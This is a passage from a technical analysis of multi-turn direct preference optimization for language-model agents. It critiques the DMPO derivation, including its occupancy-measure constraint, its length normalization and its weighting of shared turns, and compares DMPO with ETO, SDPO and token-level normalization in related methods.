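The closed form assumes that an agent can choose any distribution over pairs. In reality, it can visit a state only by way of earlier turns that lead there. For an endless process, Milosevic and Scherf write this requirement, the Bellman flow constraint, as

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} d(s',a')\, P(s \mid s',a').$$

The left side is the share of visits to $s$. On the right, $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and the sum adds up the visits that arrive from other states. Every policy produces a measure that satisfies these equations. Conversely, any measure that satisfies them yields a policy, in which the probability of an action in a state is the share of that state-action pair divided by the total share of the state.

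In the shop example, the closed form breaks this rule. The table counts visits per 100 conversations of the reference policy, again without discounting and with $\beta = 1$. The closed form multiplies the count for each rewarded turn by $e$ and leaves the other counts unchanged. It then divides every count by $Z$, which is omitted here because it doesn't affect the comparison between columns.

| State | Reference visits | Closed-form visits | Closed-form arrivals |
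|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $s_1$ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $s_2$ | 100 | 186 | 100 |
| $s_3$ | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| $s_4$ | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| $s_5$ | 50 | 93 | 50 |

At the branch point $s_2$, the agent would have to buy the wool blanket 136 times and return to the results 50 times after arriving only 100 times, which no policy can do. The formula increases the share of the rewarded purchase without increasing the share of the turns needed to reach it. When replies are random, it also changes how often each reply occurs, which the model can't control.

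Lagrange multipliers are the standard way to add such a constraint. They assign a number $u(s)$ to each state, which acts as a price for violating that state's flow equation. The sum to maximize becomes

$$\sum_{s,a} d\left(r - \beta \log\frac{d}{d^{\mathrm{ref}}}\right) + \sum_s u(s)\Big[(1-\gamma)\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} d(s',a')P(s \mid s',a') - \sum_a d(s,a)\Big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $d(s,a)$ to zero gives

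$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{d^*(s,a)}{d^{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)} + \beta + u(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(s') \mid s,a\big].$$

So a state-dependent term returns, although DMPO changed the penalty to remove it. A constant also remains, but it is now β in every task, as if Z were e, and all the information about future rewards is in the multipliers.

When we add up the discounted rewards of a trajectory, the multipliers contribute

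$$u(s_0) - \gamma^T u(s_T) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t+1}\Big(u(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[u(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

With deterministic transitions, the expected next state is the actual next state, so the last sum is zero and only the multipliers of the first and last states remain. With random transitions, each turn leaves a surprise term, as it does under the policy penalty.

Nika and colleagues follow this route in their version of DPO for deterministic decision processes. They also penalize the KL divergence between occupancy measures, but they include the flow constraint. Their two trajectories start in the same state and never end. The starting state's multiplier therefore cancels within the pair, and the last state's discounted multiplier goes to zero as the trajectory gets longer. The constants add up to $\beta/(1-\gamma)$ on each side and cancel too. The sigmoid then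 contains only the difference between the two trajectories' discounted sums of $\beta \log(d/d^{\mathrm{ref}})$. Some signs in their printed derivation are inconsistent, but correcting them gives the same loss.

They also warn that the measure minimizing this loss may still violate the flow constraint, and they propose searching only among measures that satisfy it. The problem arises because they optimize the occupancy measure directly, and nothing in the loss ties the shares of neighbouring states together. A language model avoids this problem because its turn probabilities always define a policy, and every policy produces a valid occupancy measure. But this does not repair DMPO's closed form, which still derives the relation between rewards and log-ratios from an optimum that no policy can reach.

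Nika and colleagues also note that their loss contains the reference policy's occupancy measure, which is generally hard to compute. They suggest treating its contribution as a hyperparameter that developers tune by trial. This tuning is unnecessary for conversations, because the ratio of occupancy measures reduces to known log-ratios.

### What the penalty becomes in a conversation

Conversations end, but the trajectories in Nika and colleagues' work do not. One way to handle this difference is to move a finished conversation to an "ended" state, where it stays forever and receives no reward. Both conversations in a pair then have infinitely many turns, whatever $T_w$ and $T_l$ are.

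With this convention, the occupancy penalty takes a simple form. Inserting the sum of log-ratios into the KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{\mathrm{ref}}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\right].$$

The log-ratio of turn $t$ counts at turn $t$ and every later time, because later states contain that turn in their history. Its total weight is $(1-\gamma)(\gamma^t + \gamma^{t+1} + \dots) = \gamma^t$. The right side is the usual penalty on the policy, discounted by turn.

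The average reward under $d^\pi$ is $1-\gamma$ times the total discounted reward. A coefficient of $\beta$ in the occupancy objective therefore has the same effect as $\beta/(1-\gamma)$ in the usual one. Apart from this rescaling, the two objectives are identical, even when replies are random.

So for conversations, replacing the policy penalty with an occupancy-measure penalty does not create a new kind of constraint. Everything that holds for a discounted policy penalty also holds here. With weights of $\gamma^t$, only reply surprises and artificial ends can be left over, so extra turns do not each leave a constant.

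We can check this on the blanket pair with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, which make the effective coefficient 1. Solving the shop by backward induction and weighting the log-ratios after the branch point gives 0.192 for the chosen conversation and −0.618 for the rejected one. The difference of 0.81 is exactly the discounted reward for buying the right blanket at turn 2, so the residual is zero even though one conversation contributes one turn and the other contributes four.

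If all conversations have the same fixed limit on the number of turns, and finished ones stay in the ended state until that limit, the weights also shrink as a turn gets closer to the limit. Both sides still use the same weights, so the values cancel again.

### One horizon for two lengths

The definition of the measure is also a problem, because the denominator $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}$ makes the shares sum to one only if every conversation has $T$ turns. The chosen blanket conversation has three turns and the rejected one has six, so no single $T$ fits both. When DMPO later divides by length, it uses $T_w$ for the chosen conversation and $T_l$ for the rejected one, but keeps the same $Z$.

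In general, different horizons have different normalizers. Suppose every conversation has $T$ turns, only the last turn can have a nonzero reward, and the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ on that turn is 1.859, as at the shop's branch point. With equal weights on all turns, $Z = (T - 1 + 1.859)/T$. Its logarithm is 0.252 for three turns and 0.134 for six. Even if the closed form were correct for each horizon, the two horizons would need different constants.

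Keeping finished conversations in an ended state solves this problem and removes the constant. The alternative is to count only the turns that take place and divide by their average number. The objective then becomes reward per turn instead of total reward, and a constant remains even with the flow constraint. This constant is subtracted at every turn and equals the highest reward per turn, net of the penalty, that any policy can achieve.

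In the shop with $\beta = 1$ and no discounting, this charge is 0.19, compared with 0.25 in the closed form, so the blanket pair has a residual of −0.58 instead of −0.76. A length-dependent constant can therefore be genuine, but only if the goal is to maximize reward per turn. An agent with that goal prefers a quick success to a slower one of equal value, even if the judge doesn't mind the delay. Shi and colleagues instead state the goal as the total discounted reward.

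The DMPO paper concedes part of the difficulty. It says that a policy may be unable to attain the closed-form optimum for an arbitrary reward, because each new state contains the previous state, turn and reply. It adds that in general "no loss function can rigorously optimize the RL objective" in dynamic multi-turn environments, but describes DMPO as a good approximation that is exact in many cases.

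They do not specify these cases, but one follows from the backward solution. If both conversations run to the same limit $T$ and all replies are deterministic, the values telescope and DMPO's weights are correct, so the loss is exact for its objective despite the error in the derivation. But their general statement is too pessimistic, because weights of $\gamma^t$ make the loss exact at any lengths when replies are deterministic and both conversations really end.

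Kong, Ma and colleagues apply the same constant $Z$ to dialogue in *SDPO*. The objection is stronger there because their simulated partners' replies are random, so reply surprises would remain even with the flow constraint.

### Protection against compounding errors

Shi and colleagues also constrain the occupancy measure to reduce compounding error. A model that imitates expert runs learns what to do only in the states those runs contain. After a small mistake, it can reach a state the expert never visited, where it is more likely to make another. Shi and colleagues argue that a constraint on the policy leaves the model to act at random in such a state, whereas a constraint on the occupancy measure leads it back to the expert's path.

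They cite *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020), which compares two forms of imitation. Behavioural cloning trains the learner to copy the expert's action in each recorded state. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and rewards the learner when the discriminator misclassifies the learner's pairs as the expert's. This brings the learner's occupancy measure closer to the expert's.

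For behavioural cloning, let $\epsilon$ be the average KL divergence between the two policies in the states the expert visits. Xu and colleagues prove that the learner's expected discounted reward falls short of the expert's by at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. The bound grows with its square, and an example in the paper shows that this can't be avoided in the worst case. For GAIL, the corresponding bound grows only in proportion to the horizon. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the effective horizon from 10 steps to 100, which multiplies the first bound by 100 and the second by 10.

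For deterministic policies, the cloning bound is inversely proportional to the number of expert examples but still grows with the square of the horizon. A horizon ten times as long therefore requires a hundred times as many examples for the same guarantee.

*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives separate bounds with the same pattern, assuming GAIL's discriminator is well trained. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and a maximum reward of 1, its bounds are $70.7\sqrt{\epsilon}$ for cloning and $14.1\sqrt{\epsilon}$ for GAIL.

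This supports matching occupancy measures in imitation learning, but $\epsilon$ is an error in the policy in one bound and a divergence between occupancy measures in the other. The same value may be much harder to reach for the divergence. Xu and colleagues say that their result doesn't mean GAIL is better overall.

For conversations, if both errors are measured by the KL divergence from expert to learner, the divergence between occupancy measures is exactly $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the cloning error. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a cloning error of 0.01 becomes an occupancy error of 0.1. The same policy therefore minimizes both. Any advantage GAIL has must come from its training, which lets the learner act and compares the states it reaches with the expert's. DMPO doesn't do this because it trains on recorded pairs, although the rejected runs do show some of the states an imperfect agent reaches.

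GAIL also differs in its target, because it matches an expert, while DMPO's penalty keeps the model close to the reference policy, which was trained by behavioural cloning. If the reference policy acts badly in an unfamiliar state, the penalty discourages the model from changing that behaviour.

An agent also cannot return to the expert's path in the sense that Shi and colleagues describe. In the blanket example, an agent that leaves the right product can still come back and buy it, but its history now contains the detour, so it is in a new state. A language model may well respond similarly to similar histories, but that ability comes from the model and not from the occupancy penalty, which treats two histories as different states even if they show the same web page.

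In experiments by Shi and colleagues, DMPO scored higher than imitation alone, which they attribute to fewer compounding errors. But ETO, which has no occupancy constraint, also beat imitation in the same comparison, so learning from failed runs may explain the gain. A more modest argument for the occupancy penalty is that it keeps early turns closer to the reference policy than late ones, which makes sense when an early mistake can spoil the rest of the conversation.

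## What does dividing by length change besides removing the constant?

Shi and colleagues divide each conversation's score by its discounted number of turns so that the leftover copies of $\beta \log Z$ cancel. This also cancels any real penalty for taking another turn, and it stops the turns shared by both conversations from cancelling completely.

### The normalized preference model

DMPO's version of the Bradley-Terry model compares discounted averages of the rewards:

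$$p(\tau^w \succ \tau^l) = \sigma\big(\bar r(\tau^w) - \bar r(\tau^l)\big), \qquad \bar r(\tau) = \frac{r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}}{1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}}.$$

Here $\tau^w$ and $\tau^l$ are the chosen and rejected trajectories, $r_t$ is the reward of turn $t$, and $T$ is the number of turns in each trajectory. For the blanket pair with $\gamma = 0.9$, the denominators are 2.71 and 4.69.

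The closed form from the occupancy penalty adds $\beta \log Z$ to the reward of every turn. The weights within each fraction now sum to one, so each side contains exactly one $\beta \log Z$, and the two cancel for any $T_w$ and $T_l$.

An average of occupancy log-ratios remains. Each of these is a running total of the ordinary log-ratios up to its turn, so the log-ratio of turn $t$, written $\ell_t$ here, counts at turn $t$ and again at every later turn. Collecting all the appearances of $\ell_t$ gives

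$$\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k \sum_{t=0}^{k}\ell_t}{\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi(t,T)\,\ell_t, \qquad \phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}}{1 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}} = \gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

The DMPO loss is therefore the ETO loss with a weight on every turn:

$$L_{\mathrm{DMPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\,\ell_t^w - \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\,\ell_t^l\right).$$

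Shi and colleagues' printed formula for the occupancy measure stops one turn too early, at $t-1$. Taken literally, it would give the last turn of every conversation a weight of zero, so the purchase of the wool blanket would drop out of the loss. Their printed $\phi$ does include the last turn, so the error doesn't affect the loss.

These are the weights for the blanket pair with $\gamma = 0.9$. The last two columns are for a corrected version, explained below, that counts turns from the branch point.

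| Turn $t$ | Chosen, $\phi(t,3)$ | Rejected, $\phi(t,6)$ | Chosen, from branch | Rejected, from branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | | |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.79 | | |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | | 0.42 | | 0.71 |
| 4 | | 0.27 | | 0.45 |
| 5 | | 0.13 | | 0.21 |
| Sum | 1.93 | 3.19 | 1 | 2.37 |

### Averages instead of sums

A total and an average can rank the same two conversations differently. Suppose a three-turn conversation has a total reward of 3 and a six-turn conversation has a total reward of 4. A judge who compares totals prefers the longer conversation 73% of the time. The averages are 1 and 0.67, so a judge who compares averages prefers the shorter one 58% of the time.

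A constant penalty per turn doesn't change the difference between the two conversations' average rewards. If every turn is penalized by 0.1, both averages fall by 0.1. In the blanket pair, this penalty raises the chosen conversation's lead in total reward from 1 to 1.3, but its lead in discounted average reward stays at 0.30.

A fixed penalty per turn enters the score in the same way as $\beta \log Z$, so any method that removes the constant without knowing its size also removes the penalty. The length-normalized model therefore can't represent a judge who penalizes each extra turn. If real judges do penalize extra turns, the model has to fit their choices using the content of particular turns instead.

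When the only reward comes at the end, however, dividing by length favours quicker successes, even though the judge may not. A success worth 1 has an undiscounted average of 0.33 after three turns and 0.17 after six. If a failure is worth −1, the averages are −0.33 and −0.17, so the longer failure looks better. Scoring success and failure as 1 and 0 therefore has different effects from scoring them as 0 and −1, although both scales give the same differences between totals. Shi and colleagues keep rewards between 0 and 1, which avoids favouring long failures but still favours quick successes.

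### Is the division justified?

Ma and colleagues object that DMPO's preference model counts the discount twice and that it divides by length without a proof or any discussion of the effects.

The discount enters the score only once, as the weight of each reward. Ma and colleagues write the occupancy measure of a turn as $\gamma^t$ times the probability of reaching and taking it, and argue that multiplying the reward by $\gamma^t$ again is a mistake. But the loss contains only the ratio between the trained policy's measure and the reference policy's, so the $\gamma^t$ in the measures cancels and the objection does not hold.

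They also argue that every state-action pair in a conversation should count equally, because each occurs only once. That is a reasonable assumption about a judge, but the objective they adopt from DMPO gives later pairs less weight too. Dropping the discount would not give all log-ratios equal weight, because the running totals would remain. Turn $t$ would have the weight $T-t$, which is 3, 2, 1 on the chosen side of the blanket pair and 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 on the rejected side.

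Ma and colleagues also print $\phi$ without its factor $\gamma^t$, which changes the weight of the wool purchase from 0.30 to 0.37. This may only be a misprint, but if their code used the same formula, the DMPO baseline in their experiments was a slightly different loss.

Their objection to the division is stronger. Shi and colleagues introduce it to remove $Z$, but wanting a term to cancel is not evidence about how judges compare conversations. A better defence, which they don't spell out, is that the reward term in the occupancy objective is itself an average, because an occupancy measure sums to one. If all conversations have $T$ turns, a policy's score under that objective is the expected discounted average of its rewards. Scoring a recorded conversation by its discounted average applies the same measure to a single conversation.

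This defence holds only if the goal is high reward per turn, which is not the goal Shi and colleagues state. It is also inexact when lengths vary. Suppose an agent produces the two conversations from the earlier example equally often. It earns an average of 7 per 9 turns, or 0.78 per turn, but the mean of the two conversations' averages is 0.83, because the short conversation counts as much as the long one despite having half as many turns.

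The Bradley-Terry model describes the judge, and the choice of training objective cannot establish how a judge behaves. For example, a program that checks whether the agent bought the right blanket does not divide its result by the number of clicks.

### How much each turn counts

The first turn always has weight 1, and each later turn has a lower weight than the one before. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $\phi(t,T)$ approaches $(T-t)/T$, so the weights fall in equal steps. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, only the first turn counts, and the loss becomes ordinary single-turn DPO, as Shi and colleagues point out. They also see a benefit in giving late turns low weights when failed runs end in noise.

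For pairs that branch from a shared prefix, a small $\gamma$ is a poor choice. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, only the first turn keeps any weight, and it is the same on both sides, so nothing remains to learn from. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the lowest value Shi and colleagues tried, the wool purchase has a weight of 0.009.

A low weight makes each training step change the turn only a little, but it can make the fitted policy change the turn more. For example, two six-turn conversations might differ only in the last turn, with a difference in reward of 1. If $\beta = 1$, the reference policy gives both last turns equal probability, and the judge compares total rewards, then fitting the preferences with the plain sum gives the better turn a probability of 73%. In DMPO with $\gamma = 0.9$, the last turn has a weight of only 0.126, so fitting the same preferences requires a difference of 7.9 between the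 log-ratios, which gives the better turn a probability above 99.9%.

If the judge compares discounted averages, the difference in reward is also multiplied by 0.126, and the correct probability is again 73%. The wrong assumption about the judge is therefore most harmful on late turns. A larger $\beta$ can't fix this, because a value large enough for the last turn would keep the first turn much too close to the reference policy.

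The weights also don't sum to one. The following figures come directly from the formula for $\phi$, and Shi and colleagues don't discuss them. In general,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi(t,T) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{T\gamma^T}{1-\gamma^T},$$

which approaches $(T+1)/2$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The loss averages running totals, and a longer conversation has longer running totals.

In the blanket pair, the rejected side has 1.66 times as much log-ratio weight as the chosen side. With discounting but no division, the weights would sum to 2.71 on the chosen side and 4.69 on the rejected side, a ratio of 1.73. Dividing by length therefore removes the constant but hardly changes the imbalance between the log-ratios.

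This imbalance means training can lower the loss without teaching the model to tell the two conversations apart. If the log-ratio of every recorded turn falls by 0.1, the weighted sum falls by 0.193 on the chosen side and by 0.319 on the rejected side, so the difference between them rises by 0.126. If the weights on each side summed to one, this uniform shift would not change the difference.

When conversations are long and $\gamma$ is well below 1, $\gamma^T$ is close to zero and $\phi(t,T)$ is close to $\gamma^t$. With six turns and $\gamma = 0.5$, turn 2 has a weight of 0.238, compared with 0.25 from discounting alone. DMPO is then nearly the same as the discounted loss without division, which has no leftover constant to remove. Good results for DMPO in this range would be weak evidence for length normalization.

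Shi and colleagues' derivation does not explain why length normalization works in SimPO, although they claim it does. SimPO, a variant of DPO that Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen published in 2024, drops the reference policy and scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens. Its token weights are all equal and sum to one, unlike $\phi$. Without a reference policy, it also lacks the step that produces $\beta \log Z$ in DMPO. Ordinary DPO has no leftover normalizer for a division to remove when it compares two answers to the same prompt.

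### Turns that both conversations share

In the plain ETO loss, the log-ratios of shared turns cancel. In DMPO they cancel only for turn 0, because the weight of every other turn depends on the length of the whole conversation. This too is a direct calculation from the formula. The net weight of a shared turn is

$$\phi(t,T_w) - \phi(t,T_l) = (1-\gamma^t)\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{T_l}} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma^{T_w}}\right).$$

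When the rejected conversation is longer, a turn that appears in both conversations has a negative net weight. In the blanket pair, opening the first result has a weight of 0.63 on the chosen side and 0.79 on the rejected side, which leaves −0.16. Training therefore makes the agent less likely to open the first result, although both conversations contain this turn and it was necessary for the successful one. This effect is about half as strong as the one that makes the wool purchase more likely. If the chosen conversation were longer, training would make the shared turn more likely, again for no good reason.

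The problem grows with the length of the prefix. Suppose two conversations share five turns, then the chosen one has one more turn and the rejected one has five more. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the last shared turn has a net weight of −0.21, while the turn that made the chosen conversation succeed has a weight of only 0.13. When developers branch just before a mistake, the shared turns are usually good, and DMPO lowers their probability if failures run longer than successes.

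Dividing by length also keeps shared rewards from cancelling. Suppose a three-turn conversation and a six-turn conversation share their first two turns, which earn 1 each, and no later turn earns anything. The totals are equal, but the undiscounted averages are 0.67 and 0.33.

Shi and colleagues' experiments largely avoid this problem because they pair an expert's run with a separate run by the agent. The two runs share a turn only if the agent happens to begin as the expert did. The problem matters for anyone who applies DMPO to branched data.

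The fix is to leave the shared turns out of the loss and restart the count at the branch point, so that turn 2 of the blanket pair becomes turn 0. The chosen side then has one turn and the rejected side has four. The reward weights on each side still sum to one, so the constant still cancels. It is now the constant for the task of continuing from the branch point, which is the same for both sides.

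Restarting the count matters as well as masking. With masking alone, buying the blanket would have a weight of 0.30 and returning to the results 0.59, although both respond to the same situation. After the restart, both have a weight of 1. In the original DMPO loss, the rejected side's total weight after the branch point is 4.7 times the chosen side's, which is worse than the factor of 4 in the plain sum. The restart lowers this ratio to 2.4.

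### Dividing by tokens instead of turns

DMPO divides by the number of turns, but the log-ratio of each turn is a sum over its tokens. A 300-token turn can therefore move the score much more than a 10-token turn, and dividing by the number of turns doesn't correct for this.

Dividing by the number of turns can worsen an imbalance caused by unequal token counts. Suppose the chosen conversation has two turns of 300 tokens each, the rejected one has six turns of 50 tokens each, and every token has a log-ratio of −0.01. The sums are −6 and −3. The means per turn are −3 and −0.5, so the ratio between the two sides grows from 2 to 6. The mean per token is −0.01 on both sides.

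Most recent work on length normalization in DPO measures length in tokens and usually compares single answers to a shared prompt. No constant is left over in that setting, so this work can't show whether removing $Z$ helps, but it does show how averaging compares with summing in practice.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without division by length in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*. Their method, AttentionPO, prompts the model to judge which of two answers is better and uses its attention to each token as that token's weight in the DPO loss. Normally, the weights of an answer add up to its number of tokens, as in ordinary DPO. For the comparison, they made the weights add up to one and raised $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2.0, because dividing by length weakens the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference policy.

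That increase roughly offsets the division by length, since the training answers for this model average about 360 tokens, and 360 times 0.005 is 1.8. The comparison is therefore mostly about how the loss treats answers that are longer or shorter than average.

| Benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Weights add up to length | Weights add up to one |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (score from 1 to 10) | 7.19 | 6.79 |
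| Arena-Hard (win rate, %) | 52.06 | 44.59 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate, %) | 58.29 | 55.69 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | 60.77 | 62.00 |

A language model judges the answers in all four measures. Averaging did worse on three and better only on the one that corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. This pattern would be expected if averaging made the answers shorter. Huang and colleagues speculate that averaging hurts because it maximizes reward per token and neglects the total reward, which is the difference between averages and sums described above. The comparison covers only one 8-billion-parameter model.

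SimPO's results in the same paper point partly the other way. For both base models, it beat DPO on Arena-Hard and both AlpacaEval measures but lost on MT-Bench. But SimPO also removes the reference policy and requires a minimum margin between the two answers, so its scores can't isolate the effect of averaging.

Developers still use the per-token mean. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter mathematics model to imitate a larger model's solutions, then trained it with DPO. They averaged the log-ratios over tokens so that the signal would favour neither short nor long solutions, and set $\beta$ to 5.

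They allowed solutions of up to 65,536 tokens. In a solution of 10,000 tokens, an average log-ratio of 0.01 adds up to 100. With a plain sum and $\beta = 0.1$, this contributes 10 to the score, enough to raise the sigmoid from 50% to more than 99.99%. With the mean and $\beta = 5$, it contributes 0.05. Averaging keeps small, uniform shifts in very long texts from dominating the score, which is a good reason to use it even where every normalizer already cancels.

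Dividing by length has the drawback of constraining long texts less tightly to the reference policy. A mean over $N$ tokens with coefficient $\beta$ equals a sum with coefficient $\beta/N$, so the same preference moves a long text further from the reference policy in total than a short one.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) documents how far a model can move under such a loss. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 549 preference pairs about financial filings, using the per-token mean with $\beta = 0.5$ and an extra term that keeps the chosen answers likely. In most pairs the chosen answer was about twice as long as the rejected one, so Yuan averaged to prevent the model from separating them by length alone.

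The margin, the difference inside the sigmoid, grew to about 7, and at least 96% of it came from making the rejected answers less likely. A margin of 7 corresponds to a difference of 14 in the average log-ratio per token, so the probability of each rejected token fell by a factor of about 1.2 million on average. With a plain sum and the same $\beta$, a rejected answer of 100 tokens would reach that margin if its log-ratio changed by only 0.14 per token.

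The size of the effect depends on how one measures it. Yuan trained with model weights compressed to 4 bits. With the uncompressed model, the margin was about 3, still a factor of roughly 400 per token.

After training, accuracy fell by 30 percentage points on sorting queries into five categories and by 3.5 points on writing tool calls, but hardly changed on extracting facts from filings. Yuan did not train a model with the plain sum, so the study can't show that averaging caused the suppression. Yuan also does not claim that the suppression caused the lost accuracy. The preference pairs were easy to tell apart, which tends to make any DPO loss keep widening the margin. The study does show that averaging over tokens isn't enough to keep a model close to the reference policy.

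### When the model chooses the length

In DPO, the lengths of the recorded conversations are fixed, so dividing by them changes what the method assumes about the judge and the size of each update. In online reinforcement learning, the model trains on runs it has just produced, and their lengths depend on its choices. Dividing by length then rewards the model for changing the length.

The standard update multiplies the gradient of a run's log-probability by the run's advantage, which is its reward $R$ minus a baseline $b$, such as the average reward of comparable runs. Dividing this by the run's length $L$ makes training increase the expected value of $(R-b)/L$ instead of the expected reward. With a baseline of 0.5, a wrong run with reward 0 scores −0.005 if it has 100 tokens and −0.0005 if it has 1,000. Training then favours longer runs among the wrong ones and shorter runs among the correct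 ones.

*TSBPO* (Yu, Mu and Zhang, 2026) avoids this bias when training agents for simulated shopping and household tasks. Following an earlier analysis of the bias, it sums the token terms within each turn and divides by the number of turns in the whole training batch. That number is the same for every turn, so no turn gains or loses weight because of its length.

Giving every token equal weight also has a drawback, because long runs then dominate the update. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines this in agents that call tools while solving mathematics problems. Suppose a correct run has 1,000 tokens, 200 of them in tool calls, and an advantage of +1. A wrong run has 3,000 tokens, 450 of them in tool calls, and an advantage of −1. If each run's contribution is divided by its length, tool calls receive a small positive credit on average, because they make up 20% of the correct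 run and 15% of the wrong one. If all tokens count equally, the 450 negative ones outweigh the 200 positive ones, and training discourages tool calls.

The paper gives the difference between the two methods as a covariance:

$$C_{\text{tokens}} - C_{\text{runs}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(L_i,\; \tfrac{m_i}{L_i}A_i\big)}{\mathbb{E}[L_i]}.$$

Here $C$ is the average credit for tool calls, $m_i$ is the number of tool-call tokens in run $i$, and $A_i$ is the run's advantage. The credit falls whenever longer runs have lower tool credit per token. In the training runs the paper analyses, weighting by length turned positive tool credit negative in 73.6% of batches. Failed calls make this worse because the model tends to retry after an error, which makes wrong runs even longer.

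Prignano and colleagues also had to choose between weighting by token and weighting by run in the reinforcement-learning stages after DPO training. They write that both introduce a length-dependent bias. They chose to weight by token, although they had averaged within each solution for DPO.

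## What is lost when both conversations are cut to the same number of turns?

If every turn adds the same constant to a conversation's score, the constants cancel without any division when both conversations have the same number of turns. Shi and colleagues criticized two earlier methods for accepting only pairs of equal length. Ma and colleagues make the lengths equal with segment-level direct preference optimization (SDPO), which takes a segment (a run of consecutive turns) from each conversation and discards the rest.

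### From a failed conversation to two segments

In one SOTOPIA conversation from the SDPO paper, the trained agent plays Isabelle, who wants to persuade Amara to go camping. Amara would rather avoid the discomfort, and Isabelle eventually agrees to a hotel near a park, scoring 2 out of 10 on her goal. SDPO turns this failure into a training pair in three steps.

1. GPT-4o locates the erroneous turn. Its prompt asks for a message that matters for the goal and could have served it better, or could have been warmer without harming it. Here it picks Isabelle's second message, an unconvincing case for a nearby campsite.
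2. The agent restarts just before that message. Of its five new conversations, SDPO keeps the one with the highest goal score, using a separate score for the relationship to break ties. If it beats the original on either score, the two form a pair. In the winning version, Isabelle accepts the park but suggests trying a single night of camping later.
3. GPT-4o reads both conversations and picks the part of the better one that earned the higher score. This segment must start at the erroneous turn and end with a message from the agent. SDPO then takes a segment of the same length from the original conversation.

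The winning version scored 6, which is below the failure threshold of 7. The chosen side only has to be better than the rejected one.

Ma and colleagues built 1,019 pairs this way. The segments are three "turns" long in 909 of them (89%), one turn long in 41, and more than three turns long in 69. These counts appear to include the partner's messages, since the camping segment covers "turns 3–5" and consists of a message from Isabelle, Amara's reply and another message from Isabelle. A typical segment therefore contains only two of the agent's turns, and the loss trains only on those.

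Three authors independently checked GPT-4o's choices in 40 random pairs. On average, they rated the located error as correct in 27.3 pairs, ambiguous in 10.7 and incorrect in 2. For the selected segment, the figures were 25, 13.3 and 1.7. They mostly chose "ambiguous" when a choice seemed reasonable but they could not tell whether it was the best one. Ma and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o can handle both tasks. But the sample is small, so with two errors in 40, the true error rate could be as high as about 17%. The check also doesn't cover the rejected segment, which a fixed rule selects.

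They claim two practical advantages over training on whole conversations: less noise from good turns in the rejected conversation, and a narrower range of replies from the partner.

The paper's own data give the second claim only limited support. About 30% of the errors that GPT-4o located were in the agent's first message, where there is almost no earlier conversation to hold fixed. When the agent sampled five conversations and kept the best, instead of sampling just one, the average goal score rose from 7.92 to 8.62 for conversations continued from the middle and from 8.07 to 8.78 for conversations started from scratch. The gains were almost the same, which suggests that continuing from the middle hardly narrowed the range of outcomes.

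### How equal counts remove the constant

Ma and colleagues start from the closed form of Shi and colleagues, in which the reward of a turn is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of two occupancy measures plus $\beta \log Z$. Suppose both segments start at the erroneous turn $e$ and contain $n$ of the agent's turns. The difference between their summed rewards is then

$$\beta\sum_{t=e}^{e+n-1}\left(\log\frac{d^*(s_t^w,a_t^w)}{d^{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t^w,a_t^w)}-\log\frac{d^*(s_t^l,a_t^l)}{d^{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t^l,a_t^l)}\right)+n\beta\log Z-n\beta\log Z.$$

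The last two terms cancel for any value of $Z$. Unlike division by length, this step leaves the sum of rewards as it is, so it doesn't change what the method assumes about a judge who compares totals.

The published loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{SDPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{t=e}^{e+n-1}\big(\ell_t^w-\ell_t^l\big)\right),$$

where $\ell_t$ is again the ordinary log-ratio of turn $t$. (The printed sum runs one turn too far if one takes its definitions literally.) This is the ETO loss for a branched pair, with the turns after the cut left out.

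In the blanket pair, the chosen conversation has only one turn after the branch point, so each side keeps one turn. The chosen side keeps the purchase of the wool blanket, and the rejected side keeps the return to the results. The cut removes the other three turns of the rejected conversation, including the purchase of the cotton blanket.

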